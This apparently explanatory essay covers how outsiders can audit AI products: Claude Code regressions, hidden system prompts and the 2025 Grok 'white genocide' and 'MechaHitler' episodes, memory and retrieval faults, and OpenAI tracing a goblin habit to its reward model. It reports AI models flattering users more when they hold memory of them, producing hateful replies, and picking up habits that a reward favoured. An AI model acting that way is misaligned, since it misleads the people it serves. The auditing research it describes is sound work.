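The API would have been a better control here than it is for ChatGPT, because Claude Code itself sends its requests to the API. Suppose a tester had run the same programming tasks every week from January, once in Claude Code and once through a simple program that always sent the API the same prompt, a high effort setting and the full history. If scores fell only in Claude Code, the tester could have blamed the product layer and largely ruled out the weights. To find the change responsible, the tester could then have captured Claude Code's requests and replayed them with one thing altered at a time, such as the effort setting or the length limit.

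Ordinary tests could still have missed the faults. The caching bug appeared only after an hour of idleness, and benchmark tasks usually run without a break. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that an outside daily benchmark of Claude Code was still showing normal results around the time of Laurenzo's issue. The length limit had only a small effect. If a 3% drop means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it would take about 3,750 tasks per version by the formula used earlier for failure rates, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

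The comparison might also have missed a problem with adaptive thinking, because the simple program could have had it too. Opus 4.6 also drew complaints outside Claude Code. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, posted on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, Peter_Jaeger described buggy code and unfinished plans, although Cursor's default effort was high.

ArkNill did run something close to an ablation for a different fault. Claude Code was silently cutting old tool results out of the model's input. ArkNill's proxy, a program that sits between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers, had logged 167,818 of these truncations in ten days. ArkNill then used the proxy to override the settings suspected of causing them, and there were none in the next 4,919 requests. This is good evidence that those settings controlled the truncation, but it doesn't show how much the truncation had harmed Claude's work.

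## How can the effect of hidden instructions be identified?

Claude Code's customers could intercept the program's traffic and read its instructions. Most chat apps and social media bots keep the system prompt on the company's servers, so outsiders usually have to infer the prompt's effect from the answers.

### Who instructs the model

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of instruction, which come, from highest to lowest, from the company that developed the model, the business that deploys it, and the user. For example, the developer tells the model to be a helpful assistant, a recipe service tells it to suggest healthy food, and the user asks what to cook. Developers train models to obey the higher layer when instructions conflict, though models don't always do so in long conversations.

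Each party typically sees only the text it wrote. If the recipe service's assistant starts giving biased answers, the service can't tell whether the cause is its own prompt, the developer's, or an interaction between them.

The system prompt $s$ is part of the input for every message $u$, so it can affect answers to questions its author never considered. It can also make a model's training data seem more recent than it is. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two Claude models until July 1. Claude's training data ended before these events, so Anthropic described them in Claude Opus 5's system prompt. Anyone who hadn't read that prompt might have concluded that Anthropic had retrained the model on recent news.

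Neumann and colleagues measured how much a line or two can do. They told six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists or Christians, and asked for 200-word descriptions of all 50. A classifier then scored how negative each description was. If $s_{i,j}$ is the score when the model describes group $j$ to a user from group $i$, their measure of bias is

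$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\left(\max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}\right)$$

The bias was larger when the system prompt gave the user's identity than when the user did, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output accused centrists of propping up economic inequality, but when the user's message did, the output described centrists as drawing ideas from both left and right.

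Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to where the information was placed, but the wording changed too. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which sounds like an invitation to take sides. The study is good evidence that a short hidden instruction can slant answers, but isolating the effect of placement would have required the same sentence in both places.

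In a second experiment, six models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios. For an organ transplant, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user stated this themselves. Five of the six pairs of cases kept their order and one reversed, so the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$, where 1 means identical rankings. In five of the six models, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no identity than having the user state it did.

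### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag @grok in a post. On May 14, 2025, it began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with comments on "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence. When a user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, Grok discussed attacks on farmers and never mentioned baseball (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

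xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m., bypassing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, tighten its review and set up a monitoring team around the clock. But it did not release the altered text or name the person responsible, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out.

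The explanation is plausible because a single topic turned up in answers to unrelated questions and vanished within hours, and a prompt is easy to change that quickly. xAI had also admitted to a similar episode in February, when an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. But a company can switch model versions or search settings just as quickly. In 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide?*, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions that conflict with others, but that there were other possible causes.

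An outsider who had the altered text could have given it to another copy of Grok and checked whether the same replies appeared. When a user asked, Grok generated an answer blaming a "rogue employee", but this is weak evidence because Grok has access to posts on X and may have been repeating xAI's statement.

### Grok and Hitler, July 2025

On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, xAI changed the published prompt to tell Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from members of Congress (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's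 office). The members also asked what checks on prompt changes xAI had put in place after May.

Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line, including Willison, who called it a best guess. xAI deleted that line from the published prompt on July 9, as Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) show in *Who Controls the Conversation?*

Late on July 11, xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code behind the bot had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three lines responsible. They told Grok

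- to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct;
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply;
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

Willison found from the repository's history that the line about not being afraid to offend had never appeared in the prompts xAI published (collected in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* (2026)). If xAI's account is right, people who relied on the published prompt blamed the wrong text.

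### Did the model play a part?

xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. This could mean that xAI changed the instructions and left the weights alone, which is quite believable. It could also mean that the choice of model didn't matter, which is much less so. The programmer Ian Bicking objected at the time that a small change to the system prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If he is right, the failure was an interaction between the instructions and a model with unusually weak safeguards.

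An outside experiment could test both readings. The tester would take xAI's published prompt from early July and add the three lines in all eight combinations, from none to all three. The tester would then run each version on the model Grok was using at the time, if xAI still serves it, and on at least one competitor's model. Every run would include the same saved threads from X, some hostile and some ordinary, and graders would score the replies without knowing which prompt or model produced them.

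If Grok failed with the lines and behaved well without them, that would support xAI's account of the trigger. If the competitor's model also failed, the weights would look less important; if it didn't, that would support Bicking's argument. The experiment needs 4,800 replies, 300 for each of the 16 combinations. If none of 300 independent replies fails, the true failure rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ replies). But a sample of 300 would miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies about 74% of the time, and a bot as busy as Grok could still produce many such failures in a day.

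The experiment would only partly reproduce the setup of the bot on X. xAI's update changed the code that governed how Grok interpreted users' posts, but the tester would have only three lines of text. The rest of the prompt in use may also have differed from the published one. The bot may have used different weights from the model that xAI sells to developers.

xAI's own ablations leave a gap too. Its statement gives no failure rates, and removing lines while keeping the same model can't show how much that model contributed. The instructions were also old, so presumably Grok had followed them before. If it had done so without praising Hitler, then something else had changed since, perhaps in the July 4 update.

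The bot's behavior after the fix doesn't show what effect the three lines had either. The posts stopped because xAI disabled the bot. Musk then replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, so anyone comparing the bot before and after would probably have been comparing different models as well as different prompts. xAI treated a related fault as partly a problem with the model. Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, and xAI changed the prompt but also promised "a fix to the underlying model", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

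Old posts could show whether Grok was already copying users' tone before July 7. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. The paper reports that Grok sometimes answered profanity with profanity, and one of its abusive examples discusses events of March 17. That suggests the July update didn't introduce this behavior, although the old instructions may already have been in force in March.

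The dataset is less useful for July 8. The researchers' software flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic but none as an attack on an ethnic or religious group, even though the dataset covers July. The researchers warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them, and they sampled fewer conversations that month.

### Can a test show which prompt is running?

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for companies that suspect a competitor of copying their system prompt. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a published prompt resembles the one in use.

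The tester sends the same questions to a model with the known prompt, the suspect product, and a model with an unrelated prompt from the same field. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. For each question $k$, the tester calculates

$$\delta_k = \cos(\text{known}, \text{suspect}) - \cos(\text{known}, \text{unrelated})$$

where the cosine is higher when answers are more alike. If $\delta_k$ is above zero on most questions, the suspect probably uses the known prompt or a close copy.

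Chen and colleagues generated 288,000 answers with four models on eight sets of questions. When the known prompt and a paraphrased copy ran on the same model, the test had an AUC of 0.876, meaning that a randomly chosen comparison with a copy scored higher than one with an unrelated prompt 87.6% of the time. When the models differed, the average AUC fell to 0.725. The prompt's influence also varied with the kind of question, explaining 43% of the variation in answers to mathematics problems but only 2% on a general knowledge test. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the AUC on one task from 0.978 to 0.547, little better than guessing.

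The test is designed to recognise paraphrases, so it would be poor at finding three extra lines in a long prompt. A match would show that a chatbot behaves roughly in line with its published prompt, but the published version could still omit the lines blamed for July's posts.

Hidden prompts can also cause false positives in tests that check whether a model has changed. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five models without changing the weights. The MMD test described earlier wrongly detected a different model 67% of the time, and the rank test 53%.

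One alternative to comparing the text of answers is to offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and a system prompt about tone or style rarely changes them. With 50 requests for each of 20 tasks, this method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, and it wrongly reported a different model in 7% of the cases where only a prompt had been added. An auditor could run a text test and the tool test together. If the text has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, a new prompt is more likely than a new model. This inference is weaker if the model may have been lightly retrained, which might not change its tool preferences, or if the prompt may include instructions about tools.

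Querying a model through the API doesn't always provide a baseline free of hidden instructions. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API without including the date in the prompt, and the model answered correctly. It also answered correctly after Willison added a system prompt, so OpenAI was apparently inserting its own text.

### Who publishes prompts

| Company | Published | Known gaps |
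| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Current and past prompts for the Claude apps | Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| xAI | Grok's prompts, since May 2025, and the code and prompts of its programming agent Grok Build, since July 2026 | The "not afraid to offend" line blamed in July 2025, and Grok Build's earlier versions |
| OpenAI | Instructions for its programming agent Codex | ChatGPT |

Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, although xAI had a repository of prompts. Anthropic's archive covers models back to Claude 3, so outsiders can compare versions line by line. Willison noted that xAI released the code for Grok Build all at once, with no record of how its prompts had developed.

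Even a complete system prompt may be only part of the text the model receives. Products can add tool descriptions, mid-conversation reminders and text about the individual user. Codex, for example, inserts an extra prompt at the end of a turn when the user has given it a long-running goal. OpenAI publishes that prompt along with the main instructions. ChatGPT's study mode also uses its own instructions.

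No company in the table gives users a way to confirm that the published prompt is the one running. In 2025 xAI updated its repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each new prompt there automatically when it went live. Even then, users would have to trust that nothing else reached the model. A signed hash of the prompt, produced by secure hardware, would be stronger evidence. Asking the chatbot for its prompt isn't reliable, since some businesses tell their models to keep it confidential.

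### Should prompts stay secret?

Companies have reasons to keep their prompts secret. A prompt may contain valuable work that a competitor could copy in seconds. It may also reveal safety rules that users could then try to get around, or help attackers write text that hijacks the model.

But outsiders have often recovered hidden prompts, so secrecy may hinder honest auditors more than determined attackers. Anthropic has published its chat prompts for two years, which suggests that the risks of disclosure are manageable for at least some products. Igor Babuschkin, then an engineer at xAI, argued in February 2025 that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 people, and most also wanted transparency about system prompts.

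In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which independent auditors review prompts confidentially before launch and certify those that meet a standard. They tried this review on leaked and published prompts from 88 products. Almost all the products had at least one instruction that protected users, but 39% had at least one that worked against them, such as an order never to admit to being an AI.

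But reading a prompt doesn't measure its effects. Two of the three instructions that xAI blamed for July's posts were to match a post's tone and to keep replies engaging, and reviewers might well have approved both. A review before launch would also have missed the change in May, which came after launch and bypassed xAI's own review.

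## How do memory and retrieval change what an auditor sees?

A company usually gives every user of a chatbot much the same system prompt, so one person who obtains it can share it with everyone else. Memory and search results differ from user to user, and search results can also change from one hour to the next. To explain a bad answer, an auditor needs the memory $m$ and search results $r$ that went into that answer, but a transcript rarely shows either in full.

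### How a memory system works and fails

Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, divide memory into three operations. Call the collection of stored memories $D$. After a conversation $h$, the system condenses it into a summary $h'$ and then merges the summary into the collection. When the user later sends a message $u$, the system picks a few memories that seem relevant and puts them in the model's input. Slightly simplified:

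$$h' = \text{summarise}(h), \qquad D' = \text{store}(h', D), \qquad m = \text{retrieve}(u, D')$$

Summarising can drop a vital detail, such as that a peanut allergy is deadly. Storing can leave an old prescription in place after the user reports a new one, or reject a second medicine because it seems to contradict the first. Retrieval can miss the relevant memory or return one that only looks similar. The model can also receive the right memory and still answer wrongly, which Garg and colleagues count separately as a reasoning failure.

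They tested four open-source memory systems, Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem, on five datasets of about 100 entries each:

| Dataset | What the system has to do | Most common fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional-Facts (Easy) | Remember that something is true only under a condition | Summarising |
| Conditional-Facts (Hard) | The same, with the rule spread over three sentences | Summarising |
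| Coexisting-Facts | Recall two to five compatible preferences, such as several kinds of hat | Retrieval |
| Persona-Retrieval | Recall small details about one person, and admit to knowing nothing about another | Summarising (storing for Mem0) |
| Long-Hop | Link two to four facts from separate conversations | Retrieval |

A language model acting as judge read everything in the store to find the fault. It checked whether the store held any trace of the fact, whether the crucial detail had survived, whether retrieval had returned it, and whether the model had used it. The first failed check identified the fault. The judge classified 98.4% of the outcomes correctly on 100 examples that the researchers graded by hand.

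No system did best on everything. StructMem, which stores memories as a network of linked facts, was good at connecting facts but very poor at recalling several preferences at once, while Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. Saving conversations word for word eliminated summarising errors but made retrieval worse. A stronger model inside the memory system rarely helped, so a company could upgrade that model and still have the same memory faults.

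Garg and colleagues designed Persona-Retrieval to provoke storing failures, but most of the systems failed at summarising instead. An outside auditor could not have inferred the faulty operation from the type of question, and the judge could identify it only because it could read the whole store. When the store contained no trace of a fact, even the judge couldn't tell whether summarising or storing had lost it, and the benchmark counts these cases as storing failures by convention. ChatGPT's users can't give an auditor a complete list of what it has stored, since OpenAI warns that its memory summary may leave things out.

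### What a clean test account misses

Auditors often use a fresh account to remove old memories and chats from the comparison, but this also removes any fault that takes time to build up. Suppose a product loses a vital detail when it summarises one conversation in 200. A tester's account has a 2.5% chance of containing a damaged memory after five conversations, while a user's account has a 92% chance after 500.

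Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same prompts got different answers from bare model calls than from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. Many tests still start with no memory of earlier conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), simulated users with various psychological vulnerabilities talked to nine chatbots through an API for ten turns, and no conversation carried over to the next. This design makes the runs easy to compare but can't detect harm that develops over months of remembered conversations.

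Sycophancy is probably the best-studied example. OpenAI said that memory worsened GPT-4o's flattery in some cases, and two controlled studies have tested this on a range of models.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 14 models 3,298 messages in which invented users made doubtful claims, and measured how often the models agreed when they should have objected. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about unrelated science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points. So the effect seems to come from the information about the user rather than from the extra text.

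All 14 models became more agreeable with the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Testing from a clean account would therefore be nearly accurate for Claude 4.6 Opus but badly misleading for GPT-4o Mini. The effect also depended on the profile's position. The profile added only 3.87 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation separated it from the message.

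*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 US college students chatted with GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. Five models then answered requests for personal advice with and without this context, and a judge checked whether the models ever told users they had done something wrong. Memory profiles of the students increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profiles, and GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. Unlike in the larger study, two models also became more agreeable after conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

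These studies are good evidence that memory can make a model more sycophantic, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. But neither tested a commercial memory system. The researchers chose the context and gave it to the model directly, so they measured what a model does with a given $m$. A product that often failed to retrieve the profile would show a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also wrote each message to tempt one persona, so their 6.97 points isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

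### Simulated users, donated chats and memory records

Auditors can build up a long history for a simulated user, so they know exactly what the product was told and can compare that with what it retains. They can also create simulated users that are nearly identical. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) separates a simulated user's behaviour from attributes such as demographics, so that researchers can change one attribute while holding the behaviour fixed. That study concerns recommendation systems, but the design would also suit chatbots.

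*FORGETMENOT* (2026) comes close to ablating memory. Its researchers gave five commercial agents conversations with two invented personas, then questioned the agents under three settings that removed progressively more of the stored information. In the last setting, they deleted both the chat history and the saved memories, waited 48 hours, and tested whether the agents could still recall anything. If an agent can, the product has a store that its user can't see or control.

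The weakness of *MemAudit* (2026) is that its simulated users may not behave like real people. Their instructions forbid them to thank the assistant at every turn or to write polished sentences when the character wouldn't, presumably because language models do both by default. If a simulated user is unusually clear and polite, the memory system's task may be easier than it is with real people.

Donated conversations avoid this problem. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested and donated. The researchers could trace each of the 2,050 saved memories in these histories to the message that triggered it. Only 4% of those messages explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, change or forget something.

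GPT-4o then compared the memories with each user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the memory that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the 9% may have been supported by files that users had uploaded, which GPT-4o couldn't see.

Donated records let outsiders check the summarising and storing steps of a real product. They are less useful for checking retrieval, because the files that Dash and colleagues describe don't show which memories ChatGPT fed into each later answer. The files do record which model was used, so an auditor can notice some changes of model. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the histories of 300 users also included this information. Donated records may reveal less about ChatGPT's newer memory, which a background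 process partly synthesises from many chats.

Donated conversations can reveal private details, and removing those details can also remove evidence. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Software replaced details such as names and places with generic labels as soon as the files arrived. If a remembered name or place had caused a bad answer, an auditor working from the cleaned files might never find out.

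#### When a companion's memory didn't work

Reading a memory system's internal records can settle questions that chatting with the system can't. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion chatbot they had built and run on Slack for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita stored facts about its users, observations about their habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing. When a new entry about a habit or about Lita itself resembled an old one, the software was meant to merge the two and assign the result higher confidence.

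The logs recorded 839 writes to memory. The system kept all 253 facts, but it never merged any entries in the other two layers, habits and self-observations. To compare two entries, the software split them at spaces and looked for at least three shared words. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so each entry counted as one word and no two could share three. Every habit and self-observation kept its starting confidence of 0.3.

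The habit store held only three entries in each of four categories, so new observations replaced old ones. It lost 73.6% of what Lita had recorded. It kept 12 of 61 observations for the most talkative user and 10 of 15 for the quietest.

Lita's users could hardly have discovered this. On average, they rated its memory of past conversations at 66.7% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%, although only the first relied on a layer that worked properly. Only one of the nine users believed Lita's claim that it was changing through its conversations. Users could enter a command to list what Lita currently remembered, but such a list can't show what the system has discarded. The editable list that Anthropic offers Claude users presumably has the same limit.

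Ikeda and Ishikawa classify each claim an agent makes about itself as supported, contradicted or unresolved. They found Lita's recall of facts supported. The records contradicted the idea that its picture of users' habits had accumulated as designed, but whether it understood them in some other way remained unresolved. Finding the bug also didn't reveal how a repaired Lita would have behaved. When the researchers replayed the 184 self-observations and had an AI judge compare them, the judge merged one under a strict definition of a duplicate and 47 under a looser one.

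The audit was small, and because the questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers couldn't match ratings to individual logs. They also had the source code, which an outsider would not have. But the fault follows directly from the code, and nobody could have established it by asking Lita about its memory.

### Four faults in an answer based on search

Retrieved text can affect an answer's tone, as Grok's mirroring of hostile posts suggests, but factual errors are easier to sort by cause. Two large audits of AI answers about the news provide examples. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters worked with the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of such broadcasters, to check answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested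 six models on BBC stories published the same day.

| Fault | Example | How to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source is wrong or out of date | Copilot reported a current bird flu vaccine trial on the basis of a 2006 article | Check the source against independent evidence |
| The product didn't find the right source | Asked about Indian merchant sailors' share of the world total, models gave 10–12% from English pages, but the BBC Hindi article gave 7% | Look for the needed fact in everything the search returned |
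| The model ignored the right source | Copilot named Francis as pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death | Check whether the retrieved text was enough to answer correctly |
| The answer cites a source that doesn't support it | ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle for a claim about the pope | Compare each claim with the page it cites |

Separating these faults is fairly easy for an auditor who has the retrieved text. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), a language model reads the question and the documents, and decides whether the documents are sufficient to infer the answer. A separate check marks the product's answer as correct, wrong or a refusal to guess. If the documents were insufficient and the answer was wrong, an auditor would suspect the search first, although the model should also have declined to answer. If the documents were sufficient and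 the answer was still wrong, the model probably ignored or misread them. Documents can be sufficient but false, so the auditor has to check the facts separately. For example, a page that wrongly says two medicines are safe to take together is sufficient to infer a wrong answer.

Another approach, which ContextCite made better known in 2024, is to remove parts of the retrieved text and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. For passage $i$,

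$$\Delta_i = \log p(y \mid r) - \log p(y \mid r \text{ without passage } i)$$

A large $\Delta_i$ means the passage influenced the answer, whether or not the product cited it. If a cited passage has a $\Delta_i$ near zero, the product may not have used it to write the answer.

An auditor who removes one passage at a time can miss the effect of duplicates. Suppose two pages wrongly state that the medicines are safe, and the product repeats the error 90% of the time. The rate might be 88% without the first page and 87% without the second, so neither seems to matter, but it might fall to 4% without both. This is another interaction, and the auditor has to remove passages in combination to find it.

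Both methods require the retrieved text, $r$. An outsider who has saved it can paste it into an API request with search switched off, then remove any passage. If the API doesn't return token probabilities, the auditor can repeat the request many times and count how often each answer appears. But chat products usually show links to a few sources rather than everything the search returned.

### What the news audits could and couldn't attribute

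The EBU study covered 18 countries and 14 languages. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of the four assistants a common set of 30 questions, and 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most frequent (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

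The study is strong evidence that these products often misreported the news in mid-2025, but it can't show why. Its sourcing category includes answers with no source, an unverifiable source, or a source that didn't support them. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four products were asked the same questions in the same weeks, so the gap suggests a cause within Gemini, which could be its search tool, its instructions, its model or the way it displays links. Every question also began with a request to use the participating broadcaster's sources where possible, which ordinary users wouldn't normally add.

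The BBC had done a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of the BBC's answers with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, too large a drop to be due to chance alone. But the questions had changed, three of the four products had gone from paid to free versions, and Copilot and Perplexity didn't disclose their models. Any of these could have contributed to the improvement or hidden part of it. In July 2026 the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), which suggests that it had not yet published a repeat.

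Suzgun and colleagues came closer to a diagnosis. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, with web search on. The models answered 88.1% correctly, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. Accuracy was much lower in Hindi (79%) than in any other language. When they removed the answer options on one later day, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

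Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into eight types. In 38.8% of cases the product failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it found a related source with different details. The product's model overrode good evidence in 8.2% and misread the correct source in 3.3%. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck.

That conclusion is plausible, but "retrieval" here includes steps the model performs. As the researchers acknowledge, the model writes the search query and chooses among the results, so a better model could reduce these errors even if the search engine stayed the same. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Gemini's citations were redirect links that the researchers couldn't trace automatically to the original pages. The study also appears to have used the companies' APIs, whose search results can differ greatly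 from those in the apps.

A correct answer doesn't prove that retrieval worked. With search switched off, the models still got 51% to 61% of the questions right, even though the questions were about events after their training ended. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models could apparently infer many answers from the wording and general knowledge.

How a question is phrased can matter as much as the search. When Suzgun and colleagues added a small falsehood to the questions, accuracy dropped to between 19% and 70%. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. NPR and the rating company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. The results may differ because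 journalists had already debunked much of the propaganda, whereas a detail that a researcher has just invented has no published correction.

### Why an old search can't be repeated exactly

The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes outdated information and, in a handful of cases, answers that were clearly inconsistent over time. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, someone may have corrected a web page, the search engine may have ranked the pages differently, the company may have changed the product, or the model may have chosen different words by chance. Asking the question many times each day would help an auditor check for chance variation, but not tell the other three causes apart.

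The EBU study can't be rerun exactly, even with the same models. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from collecting their articles, but they lifted the blocks for the test and restored them afterwards. Anyone asking the same questions a month later would have tested the assistants with different pages available. The broadcasters saved each answer and the addresses of its sources, but the page at an address can change. Suzgun and colleagues reduced the problem by questioning all six models in parallel each day, which makes the models comparable with one another but doesn't preserve the web pages for a later auditor.

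Saving a copy of every cited page immediately would help. The copy might differ from what the model received, because a search tool may supply an older version or only an extract. The tool may also supply pages that the answer never cites. For an exact record, the auditor needs the company's log of the search query and the text the search returned. The query may have drawn on the memory stored about the user.

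## Can a learned fault be traced to a stage of training?

A company can delete a line from a prompt or switch off a memory and see what changes, but it can't do the same with a training stage, because pre-training, fine-tuning and preference tuning all adjust the same weights. To find out which stage introduced a fault, investigators need material left over from training, such as saved copies of the model, the training text, or the scores its answers received.

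### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In 2025 ChatGPT began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first measured this in November, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

An outsider could have measured this with a large sample of ordinary conversations, labelled by model. Chatbot Arena had such a sample, and *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes its announcement of a plot of creature words across GPT models. Most people have only their own chats. Ace Linguist's blog post *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first "gremlin" in its author's chats to November 2024 and the first "goblin" to March 2025. One person's logs can't establish a rate, but they show that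 the words appeared before GPT-5.1.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and users noticed it too. OpenAI then broke down the mentions by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

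$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Anyone could have found a difference by asking the same questions under each personality. Only OpenAI had the traffic data to calculate the shares.

A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, so that prompt couldn't be the whole explanation. OpenAI suspected training and looked at answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each dataset, it compared the rewards for answers to the same problem with and without a creature word:

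$$\text{uplift} = \bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}$$

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of datasets. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, this should happen in about half. No outsider could have made this comparison, because it requires both the training answers and their reward scores.

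Even an insider couldn't be sure from this comparison that the word "goblin" itself raised the score, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again would have isolated the word's effect. OpenAI reports no such test and doesn't give the size of the uplift.

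The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had spread. Outsiders could have switched the personality off and compared released models, but they could not have followed the rise within a training run.

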